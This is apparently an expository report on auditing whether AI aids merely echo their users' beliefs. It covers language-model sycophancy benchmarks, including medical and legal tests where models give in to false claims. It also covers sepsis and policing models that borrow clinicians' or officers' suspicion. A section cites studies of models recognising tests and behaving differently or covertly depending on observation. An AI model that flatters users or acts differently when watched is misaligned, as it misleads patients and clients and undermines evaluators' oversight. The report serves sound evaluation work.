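Many tests only count how often a model changes its answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates regressive sycophancy, in which the model drops a right answer for a wrong one, from progressive sycophancy, in which it drops a wrong answer for a right one. Even the regressive rate is hard to interpret because, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out, it combines how strongly a suggestion influences the model with how confident the model was in its original answer. A newer model may change fewer answers only because it was more confident in them, as examiners were when the fingerprints were easy.

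Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure how strongly the belief a user expresses influences a model's reply. They had language models write 32 messages, ranging from sceptical to credulous, about each of 349 factual claims, and removed messages that introduced new evidence. Other models then estimated the probability expressed by each message and by the tested model's reply. The score is the slope of the reply's log-odds against the message's, multiplied by 100. In the worked example, the user's messages express probabilities of 80% and 20%, which differ by 2.77 in log-odds. The replies differ by 1.99, so the score is 72.

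In August 2026 the conversational scores of leading models ranged from +1 for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The ranking changed little when the researchers used different claims or judges. The size of the scores is much less certain, because every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on messages from one of the two prompt-writing models than on messages from the other. That difference is large compared with the 27-point range among the leading models. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well.

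### Beliefs that enter without a statement

All 18 models in that test deferred more when the user set a task instead of asking a question. Claude Fable 5's score rose from +1 to +19 and GLM-5.2's from +28 to +70. Tasks often assume that a belief is true. For example, a doctor might write that the symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and ask for a report supporting discharge. Following a user's assumption is sometimes harmless, such as when the user wants talking points for a debate, so Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. A model can question an assumption and still do the task. When a user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health claim, Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected number.

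A leading question is another way to state a belief to a model, and small changes in wording can greatly affect how often the model agrees. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as names for a cat. The choices had no right answer, and he asked about both options, so any overall change in agreement came from the wording. On average, models agreed 7 points less often with "Willow is the better choice, right?" than with "Is Willow the better choice?" But when the user said she had settled on Willow and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models, including those whose agreement fell most with "right?"

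The result also depended on the neutral question. When Parikh based the comparison on "Should I go with Willow?", the average effect of "right?" went from −7 to −17 points, and when the question named both options it was −1. Choosing a cat's name with a one-word answer is very different from reading a case file, but evaluators should still use several neutral wordings and several ways of expressing the belief, and change them with each new release. Otherwise, developers may train a model to resist one familiar phrase and pass the test without solving the whole problem.

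A user can also reveal what she hopes to find without saying what she believes. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) found that models moved their estimates towards the result a user seemed to want and away from the true effect. More capable models did this more, perhaps because they are better at picking up hints. A model that does this could pass a test in which users only state their beliefs outright.

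A user's belief can also affect the answer through the documents she chooses to share. Suppose ten documents bear on a case, five supporting each side, and each gives 2 to 1 evidence. Together they leave the odds even. If the user attaches four that support her view and one that doesn't, the odds become 8 to 1, and a model that reads all five perfectly will give her view a probability of 89%. Her selection has produced a finding that repeats her belief, even though the model didn't flatter her. An evaluator can detect this by comparing the model's answers for all ten documents, for the user's five and for random sets of five.

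A single line in a document can do the same. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of medical models that read images, uses two prescriptions that are identical except that the "Diagnosis" field reads "YES" in one and "NO" in the other. An evaluator could edit a referral letter in the same way. She should also test opinions presented as results, because Shapira and colleagues found that most models were swayed nearly as much when a user merely reported a lookup tool's answer as when the tool itself gave it.

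### Pressure after the first answer

Doctors and patients often dispute a model's answer, so several recent medical tests continue the conversation after the first answer. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, gave nine models 1,391 cases. A simulated patient then insisted on a belief about the diagnosis for three more turns without adding symptoms. The belief could be the correct diagnosis, a plausible alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ or an invented illness. The researchers varied the patient's manner separately from the belief.

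On average, the models made the patient's wrong diagnosis their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was a plausible alternative. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted plausible alternatives in 10.7% of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented illness, while Gemma-3-27B did so half the time. The most persuasive patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had long dismissed. The models adopted that patient's belief in 43.0% of conversations.

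Two control patients named no diagnosis. One expressed mild doubt, and the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of those conversations. The other only asked a clarifying question, which shows how often the answers change even when the patient neither expresses doubt nor suggests a diagnosis. After such questions, GPT-5.6 Luna changed 19.5% of the diagnoses in which it had expressed the highest confidence.

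A change of diagnosis isn't always a mistake, because most of the cases came from a difficult collection on which even strong models often start with the wrong answer. The easier exam-style cases give clearer evidence of harm. When the patient proposed a plausible alternative, every model's accuracy on these cases fell by 11 to 32 percentage points, with the two closed models each losing about 12. A test that counted only adoptions of the patient's belief would miss much of this damage, because models often moved to a third diagnosis.

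Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran a larger factorial test, with 500 medical questions, five open models and 1.2 million trials. They varied the user's claimed profession, the evidence she cited, whether she made her false claim before or after the model answered, and whether the model's instructions included the verified answer. The models gave in 2.53% of the time when the claim came in the first message and 6.99% when it followed a correct answer. An earlier test on questions from the same collection found the opposite pattern, so the effect of timing may depend on the models.

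The evidence in the test was fake, and its effect changed direction with the timing.

| When the user made the false claim | No source | One invented source | Several invented sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first message | 1.99% | 2.53% | 3.08% |
| After the model's answer | 8.69% | 6.63% | 5.67% |

A test that varied only one factor would have shown fake sources either helping or hurting the user, depending on when she stated her belief. The models' written reasoning suggests that they examined the sources more closely after giving an answer.

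The user's profession mattered too. In the follow-up trials, the odds that a model gave in to the user were 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson. Some extra weight is reasonable, since a physician's opinion is better evidence. The corresponding figures of 2.19 for a medical student and 1.23 for a nurse are harder to defend. Even when their instructions included the verified answer, the models abandoned it in 6.3% of follow-up trials.

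These rates are far below those Manoranjan and colleagues found, probably in part because the questions were about settled medical facts and the user objected only once. Ping and colleagues also found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. A published score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will behave on a particular hospital's cases, so the hospital should test the model on those cases.

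### Legal advice and conflict analysis

Legal clients usually express their beliefs as an account of what happened. In *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), legal experts turned 461 Chinese and American court cases into pairs of accounts, one giving what the client believed and the other what the court found. A model interviews a simulated client that is given only the first account, then writes a legal memo. A panel of other models scores the memo against both accounts.

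The best of 26 models, GPT-5.5, covered 84% of the relevant facts but handled only 58% of them in line with the court's view. Zhang and colleagues treat high coverage with poor handling as a sign of sycophancy. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but handled only 10% correctly. It had accepted the client's theory of unpaid wages without first checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus.

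That case looks like deference, but low scores could also come from weak legal reasoning. The benchmark varies the client's manner while keeping the belief fixed, so it can't fully separate the two. An evaluator could separate them by running each case again with the opposing party as the client. The assessment of who is likely to win should stay the same, though the advice on tactics should change.

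*Poli-Bias* (2026) comes closer to intelligence work. It has models analyse international conflicts, changing only the user's nationality between prompts. Each pair of answers scores +1 if the analysis shifts towards the user's country, −1 if it shifts away and 0 otherwise, and the average is the model's sycophancy index. A negative score is also a problem, because a model that overcorrects against the user's country is still letting her identity affect its analysis. Nationality is only a hint about what someone believes, so an intelligence agency would do better to vary the hypothesis that the analyst says she favours.

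### Whether the model recognises the test

The fingerprint examiners had to believe that they were doing real casework, and a language model may also recognise that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction whether it had been in a test, the model identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test without being asked 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Searching a model's output for remarks about tests is therefore a poor way to find out whether it can recognise them.

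The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the research group Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, while inserting thoughts about being in a test reduced it. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the other hazardous runs. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests. The paper also found that suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were in a test had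 little effect on what they did.

None of these experiments measured deference to a user's belief. A model that behaves more safely under observation seems likely to flatter less too, but that is an inference. Until someone tests it, a low deference score from an obviously artificial set of questions deserves less trust than a high one.

The best precaution against the model recognising a test is to build the test from real work. The UK institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares its test scenarios with records of the institute's staff using a model. An evaluator can take real conversations, with the users' permission and the names removed, and change only the sentence that states or implies the belief. She can then ask the model to tell the altered conversations from unaltered ones. She needs to count both how often it spots a test and how often it mistakes real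 work for one, because a model that calls every conversation a test would spot every test even if it couldn't tell them from real work.

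## Predictive models that learn from their users' own actions

A model can pick up its users' beliefs from records of their actions, even if no one states those beliefs. When a doctor orders a blood culture or a police officer searches a car, the record of that action reflects a suspicion. A model that takes such records as inputs, or was trained on them, may then produce a risk score that reflects the same suspicion.

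Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Their doctors suspect sepsis in 40 of the 50 and in 95 of the other 950, and order a blood culture for everyone they suspect has it. A model that gives a high score to every patient with a culture order and a low score to everyone else has an AUROC of 0.85. The model uses no patient measurements, so a doctor can learn from its score only whether she ordered a culture.

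In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) use the term "clinician-initiated data" for entries such as prescriptions, referrals, diagnoses and orders for non-routine tests. A test result is not clinician-initiated, even when the order for it is, because the result measures the patient. The order can be more informative than the result. The paper cites research in which patients with normal white blood cell counts from tests at unusual times were less likely to be alive three years later than patients with abnormal counts. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night usually has a reason to worry about the patient.

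Inputs like these can also mislead the doctor who created them. If she orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal, she may rule the condition out. A model that has learned from orders may still rate the patient as high-risk because she ordered the test. She may then look for a danger when the only sign of it is her own earlier suspicion.

### Predicting outcomes from hospital bills

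Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used hospital bills to find out how much a model can predict from clinicians' actions. A bill lists what staff did, such as a chest X-ray or a dose of aspirin, but not the results of any test. The researchers used data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals and gave their models demographic details, information available on arrival and the charges from the first calendar day. They compared the models' AUROCs with those published for models that used full electronic records from two hospitals, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

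| Outcome | First-day bills | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The billing models' improvement over guessing, which scores 0.5, was 87%, 78% and 89% as large as the full-record models'. The billing models achieved this with less data for some patients. They had only half an hour of charges for a patient who arrived at 11.30 p.m., while the full-record models had 24 hours of data.

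This does not prove that the full-record models got most of their accuracy from doctors' actions. Low blood pressure predicts death, and so does the drug that a doctor gives for it, so one model could use the blood pressure and another the drug and reach similar scores. The two groups of models also covered different patients, and some of the billing models' accuracy came from facts such as age that no doctor chose. The billing scores are most useful as a benchmark, because if a model can't beat them, its accuracy is no evidence that it detects anything beyond what doctors have already acted on.

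Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues found that models trained only on heart-attack patients predicted those patients' outcomes better than models trained on all patients, despite having far fewer examples. The researchers suggest this is because the same order means different things for different diagnoses. If so, the specialised models benefited from a diagnosis that doctors had already made.

### The timing test

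An evaluator can test whether a model depends on its users' suspicion by rescoring it on only the predictions it made before the first sign in each record that users suspected the problem. A model that detects the problem independently should still do reasonably well, but one that mostly repeats its users' suspicion should do very badly, because they haven't yet recorded anything for it to repeat. The score of the culture-order model in the example would fall from 0.85 to 0.5.

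Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Epic's first sepsis model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Epic's record software covers 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the university's hospital sent an alert at 6 or above. The researchers studied 77,582 stays there between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis, as signs of suspicion. They used each patient's highest score before the cut-off time.

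| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The alarm in the last row was useless because a flag did not change the probability of sepsis, which was about 5% among all the patients. The figures imply that the model flagged about a fifth of the patients with sepsis and about a fifth of those without it.

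Evaluators had usually used the cutoff in the second row. That isn't strict enough, because in 85% of sepsis cases at least one of the orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The kind of order also mattered. Stopping at the first blood culture reduced the AUROC to 0.53, while stopping at the first fluids reduced it only to 0.61. Doctors may order cultures when they already strongly suspect sepsis, and fewer than a third of the sepsis patients had any order for fluids.

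An order is an imperfect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. She may suspect it an hour before she orders anything, which makes the test too lenient, or order lactate routinely, which makes it too strict. Reporting results for several cut-offs, as Kamran and colleagues did, shows how much the result depends on the cut-off. Another 228 sepsis patients had none of the four orders. An alert might have mattered most for them, but they are too few to affect the total much, so an evaluator should score such patients separately.

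### Separating lost data from lost suspicion

An earlier cut-off also gives a model less ordinary information. Septic patients had a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of suspicion. They had probably also become sicker in between. Almost any model would do worse with the earlier data.

To measure this loss, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but not doctors' orders.

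| Model | Before sepsis criteria | Before any of the four orders | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Comparison model | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

If Epic's model had lost only as much as the comparison model, it would have ended at 0.53. The remaining 0.06 of the drop is a rough estimate of how much its score depended on the orders themselves. More than half of the drop would therefore probably have happened anyway. The University of Michigan suggested in its headline that the model may be "cribbing doctors' suspicions", but that describes only part of the problem. Neither model could pick out sepsis patients before doctors acted.

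This estimate also has weaknesses. Nursing scores contain human judgement, so the comparison model may also have partly reflected staff's suspicion of sepsis. Patients without sepsis may also have been observed for longer, which would have given them many more chances to receive one high score. They stayed for a median of 86 hours, whereas sepsis patients met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. This difference would lower the AUROC of both models and could explain why Epic's fell below 0.5.

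### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that replaced the original formula with a large set of decision trees and let each health system retrain it on its own patients. The new version also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) says the redesign addressed earlier criticisms, including the use of antibiotics as an input. However, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists medication given, procedures and nursing assessments among the new version's inputs, so the model still uses some of what staff do and think.

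Wong and colleagues repeated the timing test on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. They treated orders for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. The last column of the table uses a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before any of the three orders | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
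|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

The AUROC before any order is placed matters more than the small falls. At 0.80 to 0.90, it is good evidence that the new version doesn't rely on those orders as the old one did.

Michigan's 0.80 can't be compared directly with the 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues found at the same hospital, because the two studies differed in their patients and definition of sepsis as well as in the model. Kamran and colleagues scored only inpatients and combined two official American definitions of sepsis. Wong and colleagues included everyone who came to the emergency department and used the consensus definition, known as Sepsis-3. Following Epic's advice, they also left out patients who met the criteria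 within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, which removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. When Wong and colleagues ran the old version silently on the same patients as the new one, its AUROC before patients met the criteria was between 0.65 and 0.84, above the earlier 0.62. Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the change in patients and definition, though the new version did better than the old one at every site.

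Including emergency patients can raise a model's AUROC because many have minor problems that nobody would mistake for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals without showing staff its scores. Its AUROC was 0.89 across 198,494 encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Doctors usually have a good idea of which patients they will send home, so part of the higher figure reflects distinctions they can make without help.

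False alarms remain a serious burden. At the threshold in the table, 74% to 87% of flagged patients didn't have sepsis. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that arose within the next 12 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much better a model can look when it is scored once per patient rather than hour by hour. They first gave each patient one score, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for everyone else, the highest in the whole stay. This ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. Scored this way on 31,951 hospital stays, the second version of the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and produced six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers judged the predictions hour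 by hour, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later warnings that would have been correct.

These results are worse than others have found. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Tuttle and colleagues used the version without local retraining, which may explain part of the difference. They also compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so the model's score did not benefit from sepsis being more common soon after arrival.

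### When the answer key depends on the users

The timing test removes users' suspicion from the predictions, but that suspicion may still affect the outcome labels used to score them. Under the Sepsis-3 rule that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as septic only if staff ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient's organs deteriorated at around the same time. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule therefore counts patients with sepsis as not having it if nobody suspected or treated it.

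Scoring aids against treatment records can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors treat 80 of them. Aid C flags exactly those 80. Aid D flags 70 of them and 15 of the 20 whom doctors missed. D finds more cases of sepsis, 85 compared with 80, and only D could help a patient whom doctors overlooked. But when scored against treatment records, C is perfect, while D has ten missed cases and 15 false alarms.

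The definition of the outcome used to score an aid can also change its published accuracy. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers of Epic's first model defined the onset of sepsis as the time the clinician intervened. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while Michigan researchers who used a definition closer to the official ones found 0.63. For the model's second version, Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three definitions and got 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85.

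The timing test can become almost meaningless when the outcome definition depends on users' actions. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the clock for Sepsis-3 starts when staff order a culture or antibiotics. Discarding predictions made after those orders removes almost nothing for septic patients, because the evaluation already stopped counting their predictions at that point, and the AUROC didn't fall. It did fall slightly under SEP-1, a definition used for hospital quality reports, whose clock depends on the patient's condition.

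When they stopped at the first lactate order instead, the Sepsis-3 AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They overlook this in their discussion and report no significant fall under any definition. The model's reliance on clinicians' suspicion may not be the cause, though. Average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged patients who are true cases, averaged across thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the remaining patients were a different group with a higher rate of sepsis, and it may be harder to tell which patients in that group have it. Wong and colleagues found a fall of at most 0.02 at the same cut-off.

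Alerts can also change the recorded diagnoses used to score the model. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help qualify the patient as a recorded case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues recognise this risk and reply that the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version replaced the old one. This is limited reassurance, because the rate can stay steady while different patients get the label, and the old version's alerts may already have influenced the earlier rate. Running a model silently, as Dutta and Tuttle and their colleagues did, avoids this problem.

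Doctors would produce a better answer key by reviewing a random sample of records without seeing the scores. The sample has to include patients whom nobody tested for sepsis. The reviewers would still rely partly on their colleagues' notes, but they could also use later results and the course of the illness.

### Police patrols that confirm themselves

Police records have a similar weakness, because officers can only discover crimes in places they visit. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into the published algorithm of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen. According to the American Mathematical Society, police following its predictions would have targeted Black residents about twice as often as white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. Oakland's police were already going to the areas the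 algorithm picked. In an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, Isaac said such software is "basically used as a tool to validate police decisions".

According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it does not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) points out that Lum and Isaac used no predictions from actual police work. PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and reported that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the areas. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but software that merely copied them would produce the same result.

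*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically how the loop works in a simplified city with one officer and two areas, A and B. In the model, an urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the area it stands for and puts the ball back. If he finds a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour.

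Let x be the share of red balls, and let λA and λB be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each area. On a given day the officer adds a red ball with probability xλA and a black one with probability (1 − x)λB. The chance that a new ball is red is therefore

xλA / (xλA + (1 − x)λB).

Whenever λA is greater than λB, this is greater than x, so A's share tends to grow, however small the difference. If the chances are 10% in A and 11% in B, patrols in proportion to crime would go to B 52% of the time, but under the urn model the officer goes to B every day in the long run.

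If the two areas have equal crime, the share settles at a random value, with nothing pulling it towards one half. The balls in the urn at the start determine how likely each value is. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The police's initial belief and a few chance finds early on can thus become a permanent difference between two identical areas.

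A police force that wanted only to discover the most crimes would do well to visit the 11% area every day. But its records would then show almost all crime in that area, and a user could easily mistake this for the actual distribution of crime between the neighbourhoods.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols between the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier area, but in the urn model that share moved towards 100%. Crimes that residents report help to correct this, since the reports don't depend on where officers go. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives about 60%, which is much closer to 56.7% but still too high.

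Their remedy is to discard a larger share of the discoveries from places that officers visit more often. If officers go to A 90% of the time, the program drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. In general, if x is the share of visits that go to A, then A adds balls at a rate of x(1 − x)λA and B at a rate of x(1 − x)λB. The factor x(1 − x) is the same for both, so it cancels out of the ratio between the two rates.

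Police could apply this correction to a product whose workings are secret, because the correction changes only the data they feed in. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, it brought the predictions close to the right ratio, though they remained noisy. The proof assumes that officers who visit an area find crime at its true rate. If officers stop people more readily in one area than in the other, the correction may not work.

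### Outcomes that only appear when users act

Ensign and colleagues note a related gap in hiring and parole. An employer learns how well someone does the job only after hiring her, and a parole board learns whether a prisoner reoffends only after releasing him. An evaluator who scores a model on these outcomes tests it only on people its users already favoured, and can't tell how it would do on the people they rejected.

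One solution is to act on a few cases chosen at random. The checkpoint guard in the earlier example searched 500 of 10,000 cars and found 10 of the 20 that carried weapons. If his colleagues also searched a random tenth of the 9,500 cars he let through, they would expect to find one of the other ten weapons, and the evaluator would count it as ten. This estimate is right on average but very noisy, since about a third of such samples would contain no weapons. Acting at random is often easier in a hospital, where staff can run an extra test on blood they have already taken, than in a prison, where officials are unlikely to release people at random.

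### A lie detector and the expected rate of guilt

A user's belief could also enter a model directly, as a setting. EyeDetect, a lie detector from the company Converus, tracks people's eyes while they answer true-or-false questions on a screen. According to KSL's *Can a test detect those lyin' eyes?*, police forces use it to screen job applicants, and some states use it to monitor sex offenders on parole. The company's chief executive told KSL that there is "no room for variation or bias" because a computer asks the questions and an algorithm scores the results.

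Kircher and Raskin (2016), who both have a financial interest in Converus, describe the scoring in *Laboratory and Field Research on the Ocular-motor Deception Test*. A formula combines measurements such as pupil size and response time into a probability of deception, and anyone above 0.5 counts as deceptive. In experiments with mock thefts, it correctly classified about 83% of people whose data had not been used to build it. In a validation test on employees of the US National Security Agency, it caught only 50% of the guilty and cleared 81% of the innocent. Kircher and Raskin point out that these employees had little reason to fear failing, and that their own admissions determined who counted as guilty.

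Any probability of guilt includes an assumption about how common guilt is. About half the people in the mock-theft experiments were guilty. Suppose someone's eye movements are three times as likely if they are lying as if they are honest. With an expected guilt rate of 50%, the probability of guilt is 75% and the verdict is "deceptive". With an expected rate of 10%, the same eye movements give 25% and the verdict is "truthful". With an expected rate of 80%, even eye movements that are three times as likely from an honest person give 57% and a verdict of "deceptive".

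Automatic scoring doesn't prevent this, because somebody still has to choose the rate. The chief executive's assurance doesn't make clear whether an EyeDetect examiner can change it, so a buyer should ask Converus. If examiners can change the rate, the buyer should score the same recordings at several settings. An examiner who could enter her own suspicion as the rate would risk counting it twice. Converus could prevent this by reporting the likelihood ratio separately.

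### When borrowed suspicion is useful

A model that reflects what doctors already suspect can still inform other people. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use such models to plan beds and staffing. A bed manager doesn't know what the doctors on every ward suspect, so a score that summarises their orders can give her new information, even though it adds nothing for the doctor who placed the orders.

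This defence depends on who sees the score. If the bed manager rings the ward to ask about a high-risk patient, the doctor may take the call as an independent warning.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also propose comparing a model of doctors' actions with a model that reads scans. If the doctor's actions suggest that a patient is at low risk but the scan model finds signs of a clot in the lungs, either the doctor or the scan model may have made a mistake, and someone should review the case.

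### Carrying out the audit

An evaluator who suspects that a model borrows from its users can work through these steps in order.

1. Ask the vendor for a list of the inputs and the exact definition of the outcome the model learned to predict. Mark every input that exists only because a user chose to act, including the times of tests.
2. Build an answer key that doesn't depend on those actions, and include cases in which users did nothing.
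3. Train a simple model on the users' actions alone. If the aid can't beat it, there is little reason to think that the aid offers more than a summary of what users have done.
4. Decide what counts as the first sign of suspicion before looking at any scores. Ask users which actions they take routinely, since these are poor signs.
5. Score the aid on all its predictions, then only on those before the first sign. Keep the same cases in both calculations, and give cases with and without the problem observation periods of similar length.
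6. Do the same with a comparison model that has no inputs from users' actions, and attribute only the aid's extra fall to borrowed suspicion.
7. Repeat the scoring on the cases that users find difficult, and count false alarms per alert as well as per person.
8. Run the aid silently on new cases and ask users for their own probabilities at fixed times. Suspicion often comes before any order, and these answers let the evaluator calculate what the aid adds to it. Finding out whether alerts improve care requires a trial.

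## Calculating what the aid adds to the user's own judgement

An evaluator can calculate how much an aid adds if she has three things for each case: the probability the user gave before seeing the output, the output itself, and what turned out to be true. The user's probability is usually the hardest to get, because nobody can reconstruct it later. An evaluator can recover a missing output by rerunning the algorithm on old records, which is why the test in *Discretion in the Loop* works even where nobody kept the algorithm's risk scores.

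Using the judgement that users record after seeing the advice can make an aid look less or more informative than it is. If users take good advice fully into account, their judgements already contain it, so the aid seems to add nothing. But a worthless aid can seem to add something. Suppose an aid tosses a coin, and a user who is right 80% of the time on her own follows the coin in half of her cases, whatever she thinks. Her recorded answers are then right 65% of the time. An answer that differs from the coin must be her own, so it is right 80% of the time, while an answer that matches the coin is right only 60% of the time. The coin therefore helps the evaluator predict whether her recorded answer is right, but only because following it made her answers less accurate.

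### Predicting with and without the output

The evaluator fits two formulas for predicting the truth in each case, one using the user's judgement alone and the other using both the judgement and the aid's output. She fits both on some cases and compares them on others. With 1,000 cases, she might fit them on 800, score them on the remaining 200, and repeat with a different 200 each time until she has scored every case once. If she scored them on the cases used for fitting, the second formula would look at least as good even if the output were pure noise, because adding an input never worsens the fit to those cases. Cases from the same user or patient should stay in the same group, so that the formulas aren't tested on people whose cases were used to fit them.

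A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the two-aid example, the user is right 80% of the time, so her judgement alone scores 0.80 × 0.20² + 0.20 × 0.80², or 0.160. Aid A never changes the probability that she is right, so the score with A is still 0.160. Aid B moves that probability to 93% or 54%, which lowers the score to about 0.127. Each aid on its own scores 0.177.

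When the output simply agrees or disagrees with the user, as here, the improvement is

w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)²,

where w is the share of cases in which they agree, and p₁ and p₂ are the user's chances of being right when they agree and when they disagree. For B, this is 0.662 × 0.338 × (0.9305 − 0.5444)², or 0.033. For A, p₁ and p₂ are equal, so the improvement is zero.

The first formula must also correct the user's overconfidence. Suppose she is right in 80% of the cases where she says 95%. Her raw probabilities score 0.183, and averaging them with an aid that always outputs 50% improves the score to 0.166, although that aid gives no information about any case. A fitted formula would convert her 95% to 80%, which scores 0.160, and the aid could not improve on that.

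*AIA Forecaster* (2025) applies a similar calculation to real forecasts. It compares a language-model system that predicts events with a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. On 1,610 forecasts, made at five dates for each of 322 questions, the market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126, where lower is better. A mixture of the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the market, scored 0.106 on forecasts left out of the fitting. Adding the system's forecasts therefore improved on the market alone, even though the system was less accurate. A little of the gain could come from correcting the market's calibration, because the comparison used raw market prices.

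Comparing an aid with the user's judgement alone is even more important when the aid receives that judgement as an input. *AIA Forecaster* reports that an earlier language-model forecaster, which had the market price in its prompt, scored 0.109 on questions where the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better), so it was less accurate than the price it had been given.

### Incremental validity

Psychologists have long made the same comparison under the name of incremental validity. According to *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003), Sechrest proposed in 1963 that a psychological test should predict better than information a clinic already has, such as a brief case history and interview. The usual method is to enter the existing information into a regression before the new test, so that any overlap is attributed to the existing information.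 If an old test accounts for 15% of the variation in an outcome, a new one for 20% and both together for 24%, the new test adds 9 percentage points, less than half of the 20% it accounts for alone.

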